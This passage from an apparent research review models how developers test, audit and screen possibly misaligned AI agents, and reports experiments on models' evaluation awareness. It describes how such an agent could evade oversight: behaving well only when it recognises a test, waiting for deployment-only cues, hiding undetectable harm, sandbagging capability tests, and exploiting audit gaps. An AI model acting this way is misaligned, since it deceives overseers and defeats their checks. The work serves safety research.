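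The assumption that a designer can choose attributes freely may be the hardest to meet in practice. In the 2025 model, the designer can find or construct an attribute that isolates any share of patients. A language model reviewing code usually sees the whole change, and even ten yes-or-no facts about it can produce 1,024 combinations. The assumption is easier to meet in the 2026 model, because a designer who controls the treated share and the bounds gains nothing from also choosing how common each attribute value is.

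The bounds are still difficult to choose. The developer has to know something about how an attribute relates to soundness to know that it can never prove a change unsound, and the model assumes that the developer knows nothing else about this relationship. Fudenberg and Liang treat the bounds as abstract choices and suggest that future work derive them from the statistical properties of real attributes. Until someone does, a developer can more easily enforce a limit on acceptances than on what the adviser can infer.

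Finally, the designer in both versions decides only once, whereas *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) treats delegation to an AI as a relationship that changes over time. A developer who consults the same adviser repeatedly can start with a low limit, check how the accepted changes turn out, and raise the limit if they are sound. But a misaligned adviser that expects this can give good advice until the limit is high enough to make harmful advice worthwhile.

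## Testing an agent that may behave well only when tested

A developer could first test the adviser on old code changes whose quality they already know, instead of starting with a low limit. But if the adviser can recognize a test, the developer learns nothing about its motives from a good result. An aligned adviser always gives honest advice, and a misaligned one gives honest advice in the test so that the developer will deploy it. Both are certain to pass, so by Bayes' rule the developer's posterior probability of misalignment equals the prior. Honest advice in a recognizable test is no better than cheap talk, because a misaligned adviser loses nothing by giving it.

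*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares an agent that behaves well only when tested to the Volkswagen cars whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a low-emission mode. The paper adds that tests an agent can recognize can still show what it is able to do. Finding a subtle bug in a test shows that an adviser can find such bugs, but missing it doesn't show that the adviser can't, because it may have missed the bug on purpose.

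In the main example, a company gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests, deploys it only if it writes secure code every time, and then uses it 10,000 times. The company initially believes there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned. If a misaligned assistant wrote vulnerable code at random in 1% of tasks, it would almost never pass, and a perfect score would reduce the chance of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. If a misaligned assistant instead recognizes the tests and writes secure code in all of them, a perfect score leaves the chance at 50%.

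### Hiding which task is real

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies what a developer gains by making tests look exactly like deployment. The developer runs N tests and then decides whether to deploy the agent on one real task. In each test and in the real task, the agent takes either a good action, such as giving honest advice, or a bad one, such as recommending a change it knows is unsound. The agent knows the rules, but it can't tell a test from the real task and doesn't remember earlier tests. Game theorists call this lack of memory imperfect recall.

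Unlike a person, a language model keeps no information from one session to the next unless software supplies it. The developer can run identical copies of the agent in parallel, or return it to the same starting state before each test.

Only the real task affects payoffs. The developer and an aligned agent each get G from the good action and −1 from the bad one. A misaligned agent gets R from the bad action and −1 from the good one. Everyone gets 0 if the developer doesn't deploy the agent.

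Suppose the developer deploys only after N good results. An aligned agent always takes the good action and passes. A misaligned agent has to choose a single probability p of taking the good action, which applies to every task because all tasks look the same to it. It passes with probability pᴺ, and deployment is then worth (1 − p)R − p to it, so it maximizes

pᴺ × [R − (R + 1)p].

A higher p makes passing more likely but deployment less rewarding. Setting the derivative to zero gives N[R − (R + 1)p] = (R + 1)p, and therefore

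p = NR / ((N + 1)(R + 1)).

The table shows the result when R is 2.

| Number of tests | Chance of the good action in each task | Chance of passing every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 61% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 63% | 0.01% |

With more tests, the agent behaves better in each one, because any given task is more likely to be a test. But it never takes the good action with a probability above R/(R + 1), which is two thirds here, because deployment would then have negative value for it. Each test therefore has at least a one-in-three chance of exposing it. Chen and colleagues prove that, for any R, the agent's chance of passing falls with every added test.

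The calculation assumes that the agent sticks to the plan that looked best before the first task. Theorists disagree about how an agent with imperfect recall should reason once it is partway through the tasks, and some methods would lead it to abandon that plan. Chen and colleagues consider only agents that reason consistently, but no test design can guarantee that an agent will do so.

### Screening out misaligned agents or making them behave

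Tests of this kind can stop a misaligned agent from reaching deployment. They can also make a deployed misaligned agent behave better than it would if it knew the task was real. Chen and colleagues call the first effect screening and the second disciplining.

Suppose G and R are both 2 and the agent has a 20% chance of being misaligned. A developer who deploys without testing gets 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4. A developer who screens perfectly deploys only aligned agents and gets 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Ten tests give almost exactly this payoff, because less than 1% of misaligned agents pass.

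In this example the developer can do even better by deploying misaligned agents too. A misaligned agent will take the good action up to two thirds of the time in return for deployment. At that rate, the developer would earn 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 = 1 from it on average, which raises the total to 1.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. To get close to this total, the developer commits to deploying any agent whose share of good results meets a threshold slightly below two thirds. If there are many tests, an agent that behaves well slightly more often than the threshold will almost certainly pass, and one that behaves well less often will almost certainly fail, so a misaligned agent aims just above the threshold.

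The gain comes slowly, though. If the developer requires 6 good results out of 10, a misaligned agent behaves well about 51% of the time and passes about 40% of the time, and the developer's payoff is about 1.64. Requiring 55 out of 100 raises the payoff to about 1.70.

Disciplining is worth attempting only if the developer and a misaligned agent can both gain from deployment. The developer gains only if the agent takes the good action with a probability above 1/(G + 1), and the agent gains only if that probability is below R/(R + 1). Both conditions can hold only if R is greater than 1/G. If one bad action would cancel the benefit of ten good ones, G is 0.1 and R has to be above 10. Screening is therefore likely to be the only sensible aim for agents with access to critical systems, where one bad action can do great harm.

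The results also depend heavily on Chen and colleagues' worst-case assumption that a misaligned agent would rather not be deployed than do good work. The next table keeps ten tests and the all-good rule but changes what a misaligned agent gets from taking the good action in deployment.

| Payoff from good work | Chance of the good action | Chance of passing ten tests | Developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
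| −1 | 61% | 0.7% | 1.60 |
| 0 | 91% | 39% | 1.73 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 2 |

If the agent gains anything from doing good work in deployment, enough tests make it behave well all the time. The coding agent in the running example probably belongs in the last row, since it gains only from having its changes accepted and would get some sound changes accepted even if it worked honestly.

Kovařík and colleagues use the middle case for their coding assistant. A misaligned assistant that can't tell the 1,000 tests from real use writes vulnerable code in about one task in 1,000. It has a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes, it adds about 10 vulnerabilities over 10,000 uses. A perfect score lowers the probability of misalignment only from 50% to 27%, so the tests improve the assistant's behaviour a great deal but provide fairly little evidence about its motives.

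### When the developer can't commit

A developer who is free to decide after seeing the results can still screen agents, because it is in the developer's interest to reject one that has shown itself to be misaligned. In the example, one test is enough. A misaligned agent takes the good action a third of the time, so deploying it is worth exactly zero to the developer, and the developer's payoff is 1.6 whether or not that agent passes.

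Disciplining the agent beyond this point does need commitment. Under the two-thirds rule, the developer must reject an agent that scored 60%, even though an agent that behaves well 60% of the time is worth deploying. A developer without a binding rule would deploy it, and an agent that foresees this has no reason to behave well. A judge with a strict acceptance threshold has the same problem if it isn't bound to that threshold. Chen and colleagues prove that without commitment the developer cannot get more than the perfect screening payoff.

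If the agent remembers earlier tests, the developer can keep it uncertain by drawing the number of tests at random. Suppose the number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, and the developer deploys only if all the results are good. Each of the first ten tasks then has a one-in-ten chance of being the real one. A misaligned agent gains nothing by waiting and risks doing good work on the real task, so it takes the bad action on the first task. This does harm only if that task is real, so the developer's payoff is 1.6 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.58.

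Other lotteries can make the agent behave well in some deployments. Suppose the developer runs 0, 1 or 2 tests with probabilities of 4/19, 6/19 and 9/19. A misaligned agent is then indifferent about which task to misbehave in. If the probabilities rise slightly more steeply, it waits until the third task to misbehave. It then behaves well in 53% of deployments, and the developer gets about 1.72, which is more than it got from running 100 tests on an agent that couldn't remember them.

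However, the lottery sometimes requires the developer to deploy an agent without testing it. A developer who could ignore the draw would always run a test first, and the agent would then know that it could safely behave well in the first task. Chen and colleagues show that, by this reasoning, random testing has no benefit when the developer can't commit and the number of tests has an upper limit. For each case, the table gives the highest payoff a developer can approach with many tests.

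| What the agent knows | With commitment | Without commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Can't recognize or remember tests | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Remembers tests but doesn't know how many there will be | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Recognizes every test | 1.4 | 1.4 |

A developer who doubts their own ability to follow a lottery should therefore keep the agent from remembering its tests.

### Clues about whether a task is a test

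The agent may also notice clues, such as an oddly tidy codebase, that suggest it is or isn't being tested. Chen and colleagues find that perfect screening remains possible if every clue the agent might see in deployment has some minimum chance of appearing in each test. A misaligned agent gains from deployment only if it misbehaves after at least one clue. Over enough tests, that clue appears many times, and the agent eventually exposes itself.

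The required number of tests can be large. Suppose R is 2 and the agent sees a clue that correctly identifies tests and deployment 90% of the time. With ten tests, a misaligned agent does best to behave well when the clue points to a test and badly when it points to deployment. It then passes with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, compared with 0.7% when it has no clue. Bringing that probability back below 1% takes about 100 tests, or about 1,100 if the clue is right 99% of the time.

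A long series of tests also excludes aligned agents that make mistakes. An agent that makes a mistake in 1% of tasks has a 90% chance of passing ten tests but only a 37% chance of passing 100. The developer can tolerate a few failures, but then a misaligned agent can also misbehave a few times and still pass.

A clue that appears only in deployment is a much bigger problem. Suppose a deployed agent sees such a clue with probability q and otherwise sees nothing. If q is at least 1/(R + 1), a misaligned agent has enough chances to misbehave after seeing the clue that it can behave perfectly until then, and in the limit of many tests it always passes. With R at 2, the threshold is one third. If the clue appears in 80% of deployments, the developer's payoff is 1.6 + 0.2 × (0.2 × 2 − 0.8) = 1.52, and more tests can't improve it.

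The critical value falls as the bad action becomes more attractive. For an agent with R = 99, a clue in 1% of deployments is enough, although the agent would behave well in the other 99%.

Kovařík and colleagues describe this agent as waiting for a green flag. They contrast it with an agent that often sees proof that it is being tested but rarely sees proof that it is deployed. When the second agent sees no clue, it infers that the task is probably real and misbehaves, so tests that happen to contain no clue can catch it. Signs that occur only in deployment are therefore a bigger concern for a developer than tests that sometimes look artificial. Some of these signs are hard to remove, because a test has to be harmless, while a useful deployment usually gives the agent some power to do damage.

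### Harm that the tester can't see

All these results assume that the tester recognizes a bad action. Kovařík and colleagues relax this assumption by adding a third action, "pretend", which serves a misaligned agent's aims as well as possible without risking detection. The agent then never takes the good action, because pretending looks the same to the tester and has a higher payoff. For the coding adviser, this could mean recommending changes whose flaws nobody at the company can find. Adding more tests does not change this behaviour.

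Chen and colleagues suggest using their method for tasks that the developer can simulate convincingly and mark reliably, and that matter only when they are real. Reviewing small bug fixes fits these conditions better than planning a year of changes to a system's design. They suspect that the most valuable tasks are often the hardest to mark.

A misaligned agent loses less by failing a test if it expects the developer to replace it with another agent that has similar aims, so it has less reason to behave well. Chen and colleagues leave this case to later work, but developers could easily create it by replacing one model with another from the same family.

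### Agents that hide their abilities

In the model with hidden tests, agents differ only in what they want, but Bergemann and colleagues let them differ in capabilities as well. An agent's type combines its preferences, the actions it can take, its beliefs about the state and the quality of the information it will get. The agent first makes a report, which can be anything the developer observes before deployment, such as a test score, a track record or interview answers. The mechanism responds with permissions or rewards, and then the agent acts.

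An agent can deliberately fail a hard problem that it is able to solve, which is called sandbagging, but it can't pass one that it is unable to solve. A good test score is therefore verifiable evidence of capability. A low score is ambiguous in the same way as the silence of a sender that may or may not have evidence.

Bergemann and colleagues prove a revelation principle that narrows the search through the enormous number of possible mechanisms. Any outcome that some mechanism can produce can also be produced by one in which the agent reports its type honestly and then follows a recommendation. For any mechanism, we can work out what each type of agent would report and do. In a new mechanism, the agent reports its type, and the mechanism submits the report that type would have made and recommends the action it would have taken. An agent that could gain by lying to the new mechanism could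 have gained by imitating the other type in the old one.

The mechanism has to make being both honest and obedient worthwhile for the agent. Otherwise an agent could understate its abilities to get looser rules and then use the abilities it had hidden. When the sets of types, actions and signals are finite, a computer can check in polynomial time whether a given policy meets these conditions, but finding the best policy can be much harder.

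Bergemann and colleagues apply this to sandbagging with a model that has the same states and squared losses as the earlier software release example. The agent again knows the right share of users, θ, and prefers θ + b, where b is its bias, but now it carries out the release itself. The agent's capability is the largest release it can manage. After testing the agent, the developer sets a cap on the release.

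If the developer knew the bias, the best cap would equal the average right share over the states in which it binds. The cap binds when θ is between cap − b and 1, and the average of that range is (1 + cap − b)/2. Setting this equal to the cap gives

cap = 1 − b,

so a more biased agent should get a tighter cap.

Now suppose the developer faces one of two equally likely agents. The less capable one can manage a release to 80% of users, and the more capable one can manage a release to everyone. One has a bias of 0.1 and the other a bias of 0.4. The table lists the less capable agent's cap first.

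| Agent with the larger bias | Best caps if the developer knew the type | Best caps when the agent can sandbag | Developer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less capable | 60% and 90% | 60% and 90% | 0.042 |
| More capable | 80% and 60% | 71% for both | 0.047 |

In the first case, the more capable agent would only get a tighter cap by sandbagging. The less capable agent would like the looser cap but can't pass the test for it. The developer therefore does as well as it would with full information.

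In the second case, the developer wants to give the more capable agent the tighter cap, but that agent can fail the test and get an 80% cap instead. So the developer has to give it a cap at least as high as the other agent's, and does best by setting one cap for both. At that cap, (1 − cap)² equals the average squared bias, which is 0.085. The developer could have set the same cap without running any tests.

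Bergemann and colleagues prove both results for a continuous range of capabilities. If bias falls as capability rises, testing achieves the full-information payoff, and if bias rises with capability, eliciting the agent's type is futile. If agents of middling capability are the most biased, the best policy sets the same cap for a range of agents and a looser cap for those that prove themselves highly capable.

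Nobody, including the developer, knows which case applies. Bergemann and colleagues note that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have policies that set stricter conditions for models that test as more capable. A model that expected these conditions and wanted to avoid them would have a reason to sandbag, or deliberately underperform. Such a policy can still work for models that don't sandbag, and better methods for exposing hidden abilities would make it work for more models. The framework also covers agents that score one another or compete for linked rewards, and weak monitors that oversee stronger agents.

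### Evidence from current models

Current models often suspect that they are in a test, and the suspicion seems to affect their choices. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic's investigations found Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 to be more aware of their situation than its other recent models. The post also quotes Anthropic's system card, in which an analysis of Mythos 5.2's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether these choices made the model look better or worse.

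Two small experiments suggest that awareness of being tested can make a model look better. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which models tend to cheat and added a line saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of runs, down from 34%, while Fable 5.1 barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. The comparison covers a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. In an older experiment, described in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Anthropic suppressed features inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content, and the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more.

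OpenAI has found a gap in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed its success rate substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects.

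These models don't behave like the misaligned agent in the theory, which performs best when it suspects a test. Some may simply have misunderstood the test's purpose. A developer therefore can't correct for awareness by assuming test results are always too favourable, and has to measure the gap for each model.

A high rate of suspicion also isn't enough to make hidden tests fail. If an agent suspects a test as often in deployment as in testing, its suspicion doesn't help it tell the two apart and may even keep it well behaved. The developer needs to know how much the rate differs between testing and deployment.

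One way to narrow the difference is to build tests from real work. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message and had a new model write the next reply. The new model showed signs of thinking it was being tested about as often as models do in real use, and far less often than in traditional evaluations.

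The replayed conversations also helped predict how new models would behave after release. Across several releases in the GPT-5 series, the rates of some types of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replaying conversations correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these 13 changes, while tests built from deliberately difficult prompts correctly predicted 7. It estimated exact rates less accurately, and for GPT-5.4 its estimates were on average no better than assuming that nothing would change. Its worst estimate for that model was 1.7 instances of one misbehaviour per 100,000 replies, when the actual rate was 35.2.

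Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the replay and the real environment, which are hardest to avoid when a model uses tools. This is a serious limitation for testing a coding adviser, because to replay an old pull request convincingly, the developer has to restore the repository, the test results and anything else the adviser might look up, as they were at the time.

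An agent may still be able to recognize a test even if it shows suspicion equally often in tests and in deployment. It may notice a difference without mentioning it, or notice it only in rare deployments that the replayed sample doesn't include. Developers could also limit what models know about testing. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train and evaluate them*, proposes removing details of specific evaluations and oversight methods from pretraining data. Cam considers this technically feasible but says the case for it rests largely on intuition and conceptual arguments, and that experiments should come before any formal recommendation.

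## Checking claims, auditing and setting penalties

Even if tests can't reveal an agent's motives, a judge can check some of the work the agent submits. Checks take time and money, so the judge has to choose which claims to check, and the agent can take this into account when it decides what to claim.

A check is worth most when the judge is least sure what to do. Suppose the coding judge could run a perfect check before deciding whether to accept a change that is sound with probability p. It would accept the change only if it was sound, for an average payoff of p. Without the check, its average payoff is 0 if p is below one half and 2p − 1 otherwise. The check is therefore worth p below one half and 1 − p above it. That is 0.3 at the prior of 0.3, but only 0.05 for a change that is 95% likely to be sound.

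Errors reduce this value quickly. If the check is right 80% of the time, 24% of all submissions are sound and pass, and 14% are unsound and pass, so the check is worth only 0.24 − 0.14 = 0.1. If it is right 70% of the time or less, it is worth nothing, because even a submission that passes is no more likely to be sound than unsound.

### Spending a limited checking budget

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tests how language models use a checking budget. In its game, MixTalk, the sender knows 12 or 24 facts, each with a value from 0 to 4, and the judge has tools that can check half of them. The settings are job applications, medical insurance claims and used-car listings. A car buyer, for instance, can check how complete the service record is but not how comfortable the ride feels.

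The sender states values for as many facts as it likes, with a deduction from its payoff for each, and adds a short written statement. The judge can then make between two and eight checks, depending on the version. Each check also carries a deduction, and some are unreliable. Finally, the judge estimates every fact, including those the sender left out. The sender gains from accurate estimates of some facts and from high estimates of others. If a fully reliable check contradicts one of the sender's claims, the sender loses its whole reward for persuasion in that episode.

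Five models from 2025 played both roles, with 90 episodes for each pairing at each size. The table shows the results with 12 facts. A judge's payoff is its accuracy score minus its spending, apart from rounding.

| Model | Payoff as sender | Accuracy as judge | Spending on checks | Payoff as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
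| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.47 | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 |

The judges estimated the facts about equally well, so the differences in their payoffs came almost entirely from what they spent on checks. The same was true with 24 facts, where accuracy ranged only from 0.75 to 0.77.

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that better senders tend to be worse judges. Kimi K2 Thinking and Gemini 3 Flash fit this pattern well, but GPT-4.1 mini was below average in both roles, and five models are too few to settle the matter. GPT-4.1 mini earned 0.47 as a sender without making any false claims, compared with 0.53 for Kimi, which fabricated and exaggerated freely. Lying may therefore have brought only a modest gain under these rules.

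To isolate the effect of checking, the researchers ran Grok as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the judge under two other sets of rules. Under cheap-talk rules, where claims didn't reduce the sender's payoff and the judge couldn't check them, the sender fabricated and exaggerated much more. Under disclosure rules, where the judge automatically saw the true value of every fact the sender mentioned, the sender mostly stopped fabricating and left out unfavourable facts instead. The judge's estimates were most accurate under disclosure and least accurate under cheap talk. Unraveling may be incomplete when stating a fact reduces the sender's payoff, because the sender may omit the fact just to avoid that reduction.

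Mahmud and colleagues also made a playbook from the tournament. For each episode and sender, they found the judge with the highest payoff, then calculated how often these winning judges checked each type of claim and how much the judges spent. They put these statistics into Grok's prompt, along with a spending cap of 1.25 times the winners' average.

The playbook raised Grok's payoff as a judge by 0.8% with 12 facts and by 6.5% with 24, mainly because Grok spent 3% and 19% less. Grok's shortfall against the best judge in each episode, measured for the sender for which this gap was largest, shrank by 5% and 24%. With 24 facts, Grok's payoff reached about 0.53 with the playbook, still below 0.56 for GPT-5 mini and 0.57 for Gemini without it. The test covered only one judge and reused the senders' original messages, so it doesn't show what would happen if senders could learn the playbook and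 lie about the facts a judge following it would skip.

### Inspecting only what the agent proposes

A coding agent may write several candidate fixes and know which ones work, while the judge must spend resources to inspect each one. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) studies a judge that must choose at most one of several options. Option i is worth Xᵢ to the judge and costs cᵢ to inspect. The judge knows only how likely each possible value is. The agent knows all the values, but it has its own preferences and can lie. The judge may ask the agent for advice, inspect any options, or take one without inspecting it.

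Finding the best mechanism for this problem is NP-hard, but the better of two simple rules does reasonably well. Under the blind rule, the judge takes the option with the highest expected value, without asking the agent or inspecting anything. Under the proposal rule, the judge asks the agent to name one option, inspects it, accepts it only if Xᵢ − cᵢ reaches a threshold, and otherwise takes nothing. The main theorem is that if asking the agent is free and the options' values are independent, the better of the two rules earns at least a third of what the best mechanism earns, when each faces the agent whose preferences suit it worst.

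In the proof, let A be the highest expected value of any single option, and let B be the expected value of the best option after subtracting its inspection cost (counted as zero if the cost exceeds the value). Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that no mechanism can guarantee more than A + B. The blind rule earns A, and the proposal rule earns at least B/2 with a suitable threshold. If M is the larger of A and B/2, then A ≤ M and B ≤ 2M, so A + B ≤ 3M.

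The B/2 guarantee comes from a result by the computer scientists Jon and Robert Kleinberg, and a threshold of B/2 achieves it. Let s be the probability that at least one option meets the threshold. With probability s, the judge earns at least B/2, plus whatever the accepted option is worth above the threshold. For any given option, the chance that no other option qualifies is at least 1 − s, and in that case the agent has no alternative to proposing it if it qualifies. The options' expected excesses over the threshold add up to at least B/2, so they contribute at least (1 − s)B/2 to the judge's expected earnings. The total is therefore at least sB/2 + (1 − s)B/2 = B/2.

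Suppose the agent has written ten independent fixes for a bug, each of which works with probability 0.1. A working fix is worth 1, a useless one is worth 0, and inspecting a fix costs 0.08. Without the agent, the judge does best to inspect up to nine fixes, stopping if one works, and otherwise accept the tenth without inspecting it. This earns only 0.16, because inspection costs use up most of the expected value. Under the proposal rule, the agent can get a fix accepted only if it works. At least one works with probability 0.65, and the judge then inspects only that one, so it earns 0.65 × 0.92, or about 0.60. The upper limit, A + B, is 0.70.

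The judge must commit in advance to inspecting whatever the agent proposes and to the threshold for accepting it. As with the stricter acceptance thresholds, a judge without a binding rule would accept options below the threshold, because once it has done the inspection, any option with a positive value is better than nothing.

The theorem assumes that values can't be negative, so the judge never loses by taking an option blindly, but a coding judge loses 1 by accepting an unsound change. The theorem also assumes that an agent with nothing acceptable to offer stays silent, although it would lose nothing by proposing junk. If it always proposed something, the judge in the example would earn 0.57 instead of 0.60. A small penalty for failed proposals would prevent this. The judge may also lose something by asking the agent. If that loss is a quarter of B, the guarantee falls from a third to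 a quarter of the best mechanism's payoff.

The guarantee of one third is also conservative. In the worst case that Hajiaghayi and colleagues construct, the judge chooses the blind rule because it counts only the guaranteed payoff of B/2 for the proposal rule. If the judge estimated the proposal rule's actual payoff, it would choose that rule and earn about two thirds of the maximum.

### Why a heavier penalty may not improve behaviour

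If the proposal rule works, every proposal passes inspection, and the inspections start to seem wasteful. A judge free to skip them would do so, and the agent could then propose anything. Economists call this an inspection game. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies it to an agent and an AI auditor that learn together.

In each task, the agent is either aligned or misaligned. Misalignment could mean submitting a plausible solution that the agent has reason to think is wrong. Suppose this gives the agent an extra reward of 0.5, called the temptation, perhaps because earlier training favoured confident answers. An audit that finds misalignment lowers the agent's reward by 2, called the penalty gap. The auditor gains 1 for catching misaligned work. It loses 0.1 for every audit and a further 0.2 if the audited work is aligned, which is a false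 positive.

Let a be the probability that the agent is aligned and q the probability of an audit. Misalignment gains the agent 0.5 and costs it 2q on average, so the agent is indifferent when

q = 0.5/2 = 0.25.

An audit earns the auditor 1 with probability 1 − a and costs it 0.2 with probability a, on top of the fixed 0.1. The auditor's expected gain is (1 − a) − 0.2a − 0.1 = 0.9 − 1.2a, which is zero when

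a = 0.9/1.2 = 0.75.

In the only equilibrium, the agent is aligned 75% of the time and the auditor checks 25% of the work. If the agent were always aligned, the auditor would stop checking, and the agent would then gain from misalignment. If the agent were always misaligned, the auditor would check everything, and the agent would then do better by being aligned.

Doubling the penalty gap to 4 halves the audit rate to 12.5% and leaves alignment at 75%. The penalty affects only the agent's payoff, so it changes the audit rate that makes the agent indifferent. Alignment depends on when auditing stops being worthwhile for the auditor, whose payoffs haven't changed. The table shows the effects of other changes, each starting from the original numbers.

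| Change | Work that is aligned | Work the auditor checks | Work that is misaligned and unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 25% | 19% |
| Penalty gap raised from 2 to 4 | 75% | 12.5% | 22% |
| Temptation raised from 0.5 to 1 | 75% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Audit cost halved to 0.05 | 79% | 25% | 16% |
| Catch reward raised from 1 to 3 | 91% | 25% | 7% |

The heavier penalty lets more misaligned work through unchecked, because it reduces auditing without improving behaviour. To improve behaviour, the developer has to reduce the resources each audit takes or increase the reward for catching misaligned work.

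This result depends on the auditor being free to decide when to audit. If the developer instead hard-codes a random audit of slightly more than 25% of submissions, the agent's best strategy is to be aligned every time. Doubling the penalty gap then lets the developer halve the number of audits without any loss of alignment. Agarwal and colleagues suggest a protocol with this kind of commitment. The auditor flags suspicious answers, and a judge reviews every flagged answer and a random share of the rest, so an auditor that never flags anything can't hide errors completely.

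### Changing the rewards during training

An agent and an auditor that learn together may never settle at the equilibrium. When most of the work is aligned, training discourages the auditor from auditing. Once audits become rare, training pushes the agent back towards misalignment, audits become worthwhile again, and the cycle repeats. Aligned work with no audits, the outcome a developer would like best, isn't an equilibrium.

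Agarwal and colleagues therefore change the rewards over time. Models adjust gradually during training, so a controller that keeps changing the rewards could hold them close to aligned, unaudited work, where they wouldn't stay on their own. The controller can't directly observe the agent's or the auditor's probabilities, so it picks a set of rewards, lets both models train on it for a while, measures their performance on fresh tasks, and uses the result to help choose the next set.

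In the experiment, both models started as Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open-weight model. The agent either wrote a Python solution to a programming problem or abstained. The auditor saw the solution and either wrote one test meant to expose a bug or abstained. The researchers scored each outcome by its value to them, from 1 for a correct solution with no false alarm to −1 for a wrong solution that the auditor missed. A caught bug scored 0.5 and an abstention 0.1. The controller chose among eight sets of rewards over 80 rounds.

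A hallucination here is a wrong solution that the agent submits instead of abstaining. The hallucination rate on held-out problems fell from 61.9% of all samples to 28.6%, which is 52% lower than the best of three fixed-reward methods, which ended at 59.8%, 60.8% and 62.2%. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming contest problems, the rate was 56.75%. That is 32% lower than the 84% rate of a baseline that trained both models on fixed rewards of 0 or 1.

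Much of the improvement came from abstaining more often. On LiveCodeBench, the trained agent solved fewer problems than that baseline. It also scored lower than both the baseline and the untrained model on the researchers' own scale, which they attribute to its frequent abstentions. But the agent mostly skipped problems it could not solve. When the researchers forced it to answer the LiveCodeBench problems it had skipped, it failed 99% of them, compared with 85% of all the problems. A low hallucination rate means little without a check like this, because an agent trained alone with a reward of 0.1 for abstaining learned to abstain 97.5% of the time.

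It is less clear that the controller's choices mattered. The controller used each of the eight sets of rewards between 8 and 11 times, and its final estimates of their value ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278. Varying the rewards may have been enough to produce the benefit, and the main comparison has no baseline that switches between reward sets at random. The researchers also ran each method only once.

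With one of the fixed sets of rewards, the auditor abstained 99.7% of the time by the middle of training. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as inspection-game behavior, with audits disappearing as correct solutions became common. But about 60% of the agent's samples were still wrong at the end of training, so the auditor still had many errors to catch. These rewards also penalized the auditor by 2 for an invalid test and 1 for a false alarm, while giving it only 1 for a catch, so a weak auditor may have scored better by abstaining.

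### When the checker makes mistakes

In the basic inspection game, an audit is always correct. Errors weaken deterrence because they reduce the difference between how often misaligned and aligned work is penalized. Suppose an audit flags 90% of misaligned work but also 10% of aligned work. At an audit rate of q, misalignment raises the agent's expected penalty by 2q × (0.9 − 0.1), so the developer has to audit at least about 31% of submissions instead of 25%. If the audit flags 60% of misaligned work and 40% of aligned work, even auditing every submission would not deter misalignment, and the developer needs a larger penalty or a more accurate audit.

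Errors can also distort the auditor's incentives. In Agarwal and colleagues' version of the model with noisy verdicts, the auditor earns the catch reward for every adverse verdict, including mistaken ones. With the 10% error rate and the original costs, a catch reward above 2.8 makes auditing profitable even when the agent is always aligned. The auditor then checks everything, and a tenth of the aligned work is wrongly penalized.

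A judge can reduce the effect of errors by requiring a claim to pass several checks. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, calculate how many it needs. In their model, a language model defends a claim and a person checks selected details. Let q now be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly, and let c be the lowest probability that the checker does carry it out correctly. A false claim is sure to fail only if the checker makes no mistake and the check exposes the error, so it passes with a probability of at most

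1 − c(1 − q).

The checker keeps a running score that starts at 1, and divides it by this bound each time a check passes. To keep the probability of accepting a false claim below δ, it accepts only when the score reaches 1/δ. It rejects the claim if any check fails or time runs out. Zhang and colleagues prove that this works even if the language model adapts its answers to everything so far.

True claims can also fail, and each additional check gives the checker another chance to make a mistake. The probability of accepting a true claim is at least the probability that the language model answers adequately times the probability that the checker makes no mistake, multiplied across all checks. The table assumes that the language model always answers adequately, that δ is 5%, and that a correctly performed check catches a false claim half the time.

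| Checks carried out correctly | Passes needed | Highest chance of accepting a false claim | Lowest chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 3.1% | 100% |
| 98% | 5 | 3.5% | 90% |
| 90% | 6 | 2.8% | 53% |
| 70% | 7 | 4.9% | 8% |

An unreliable checker can therefore still protect against false claims, but may reject most true ones in the process.

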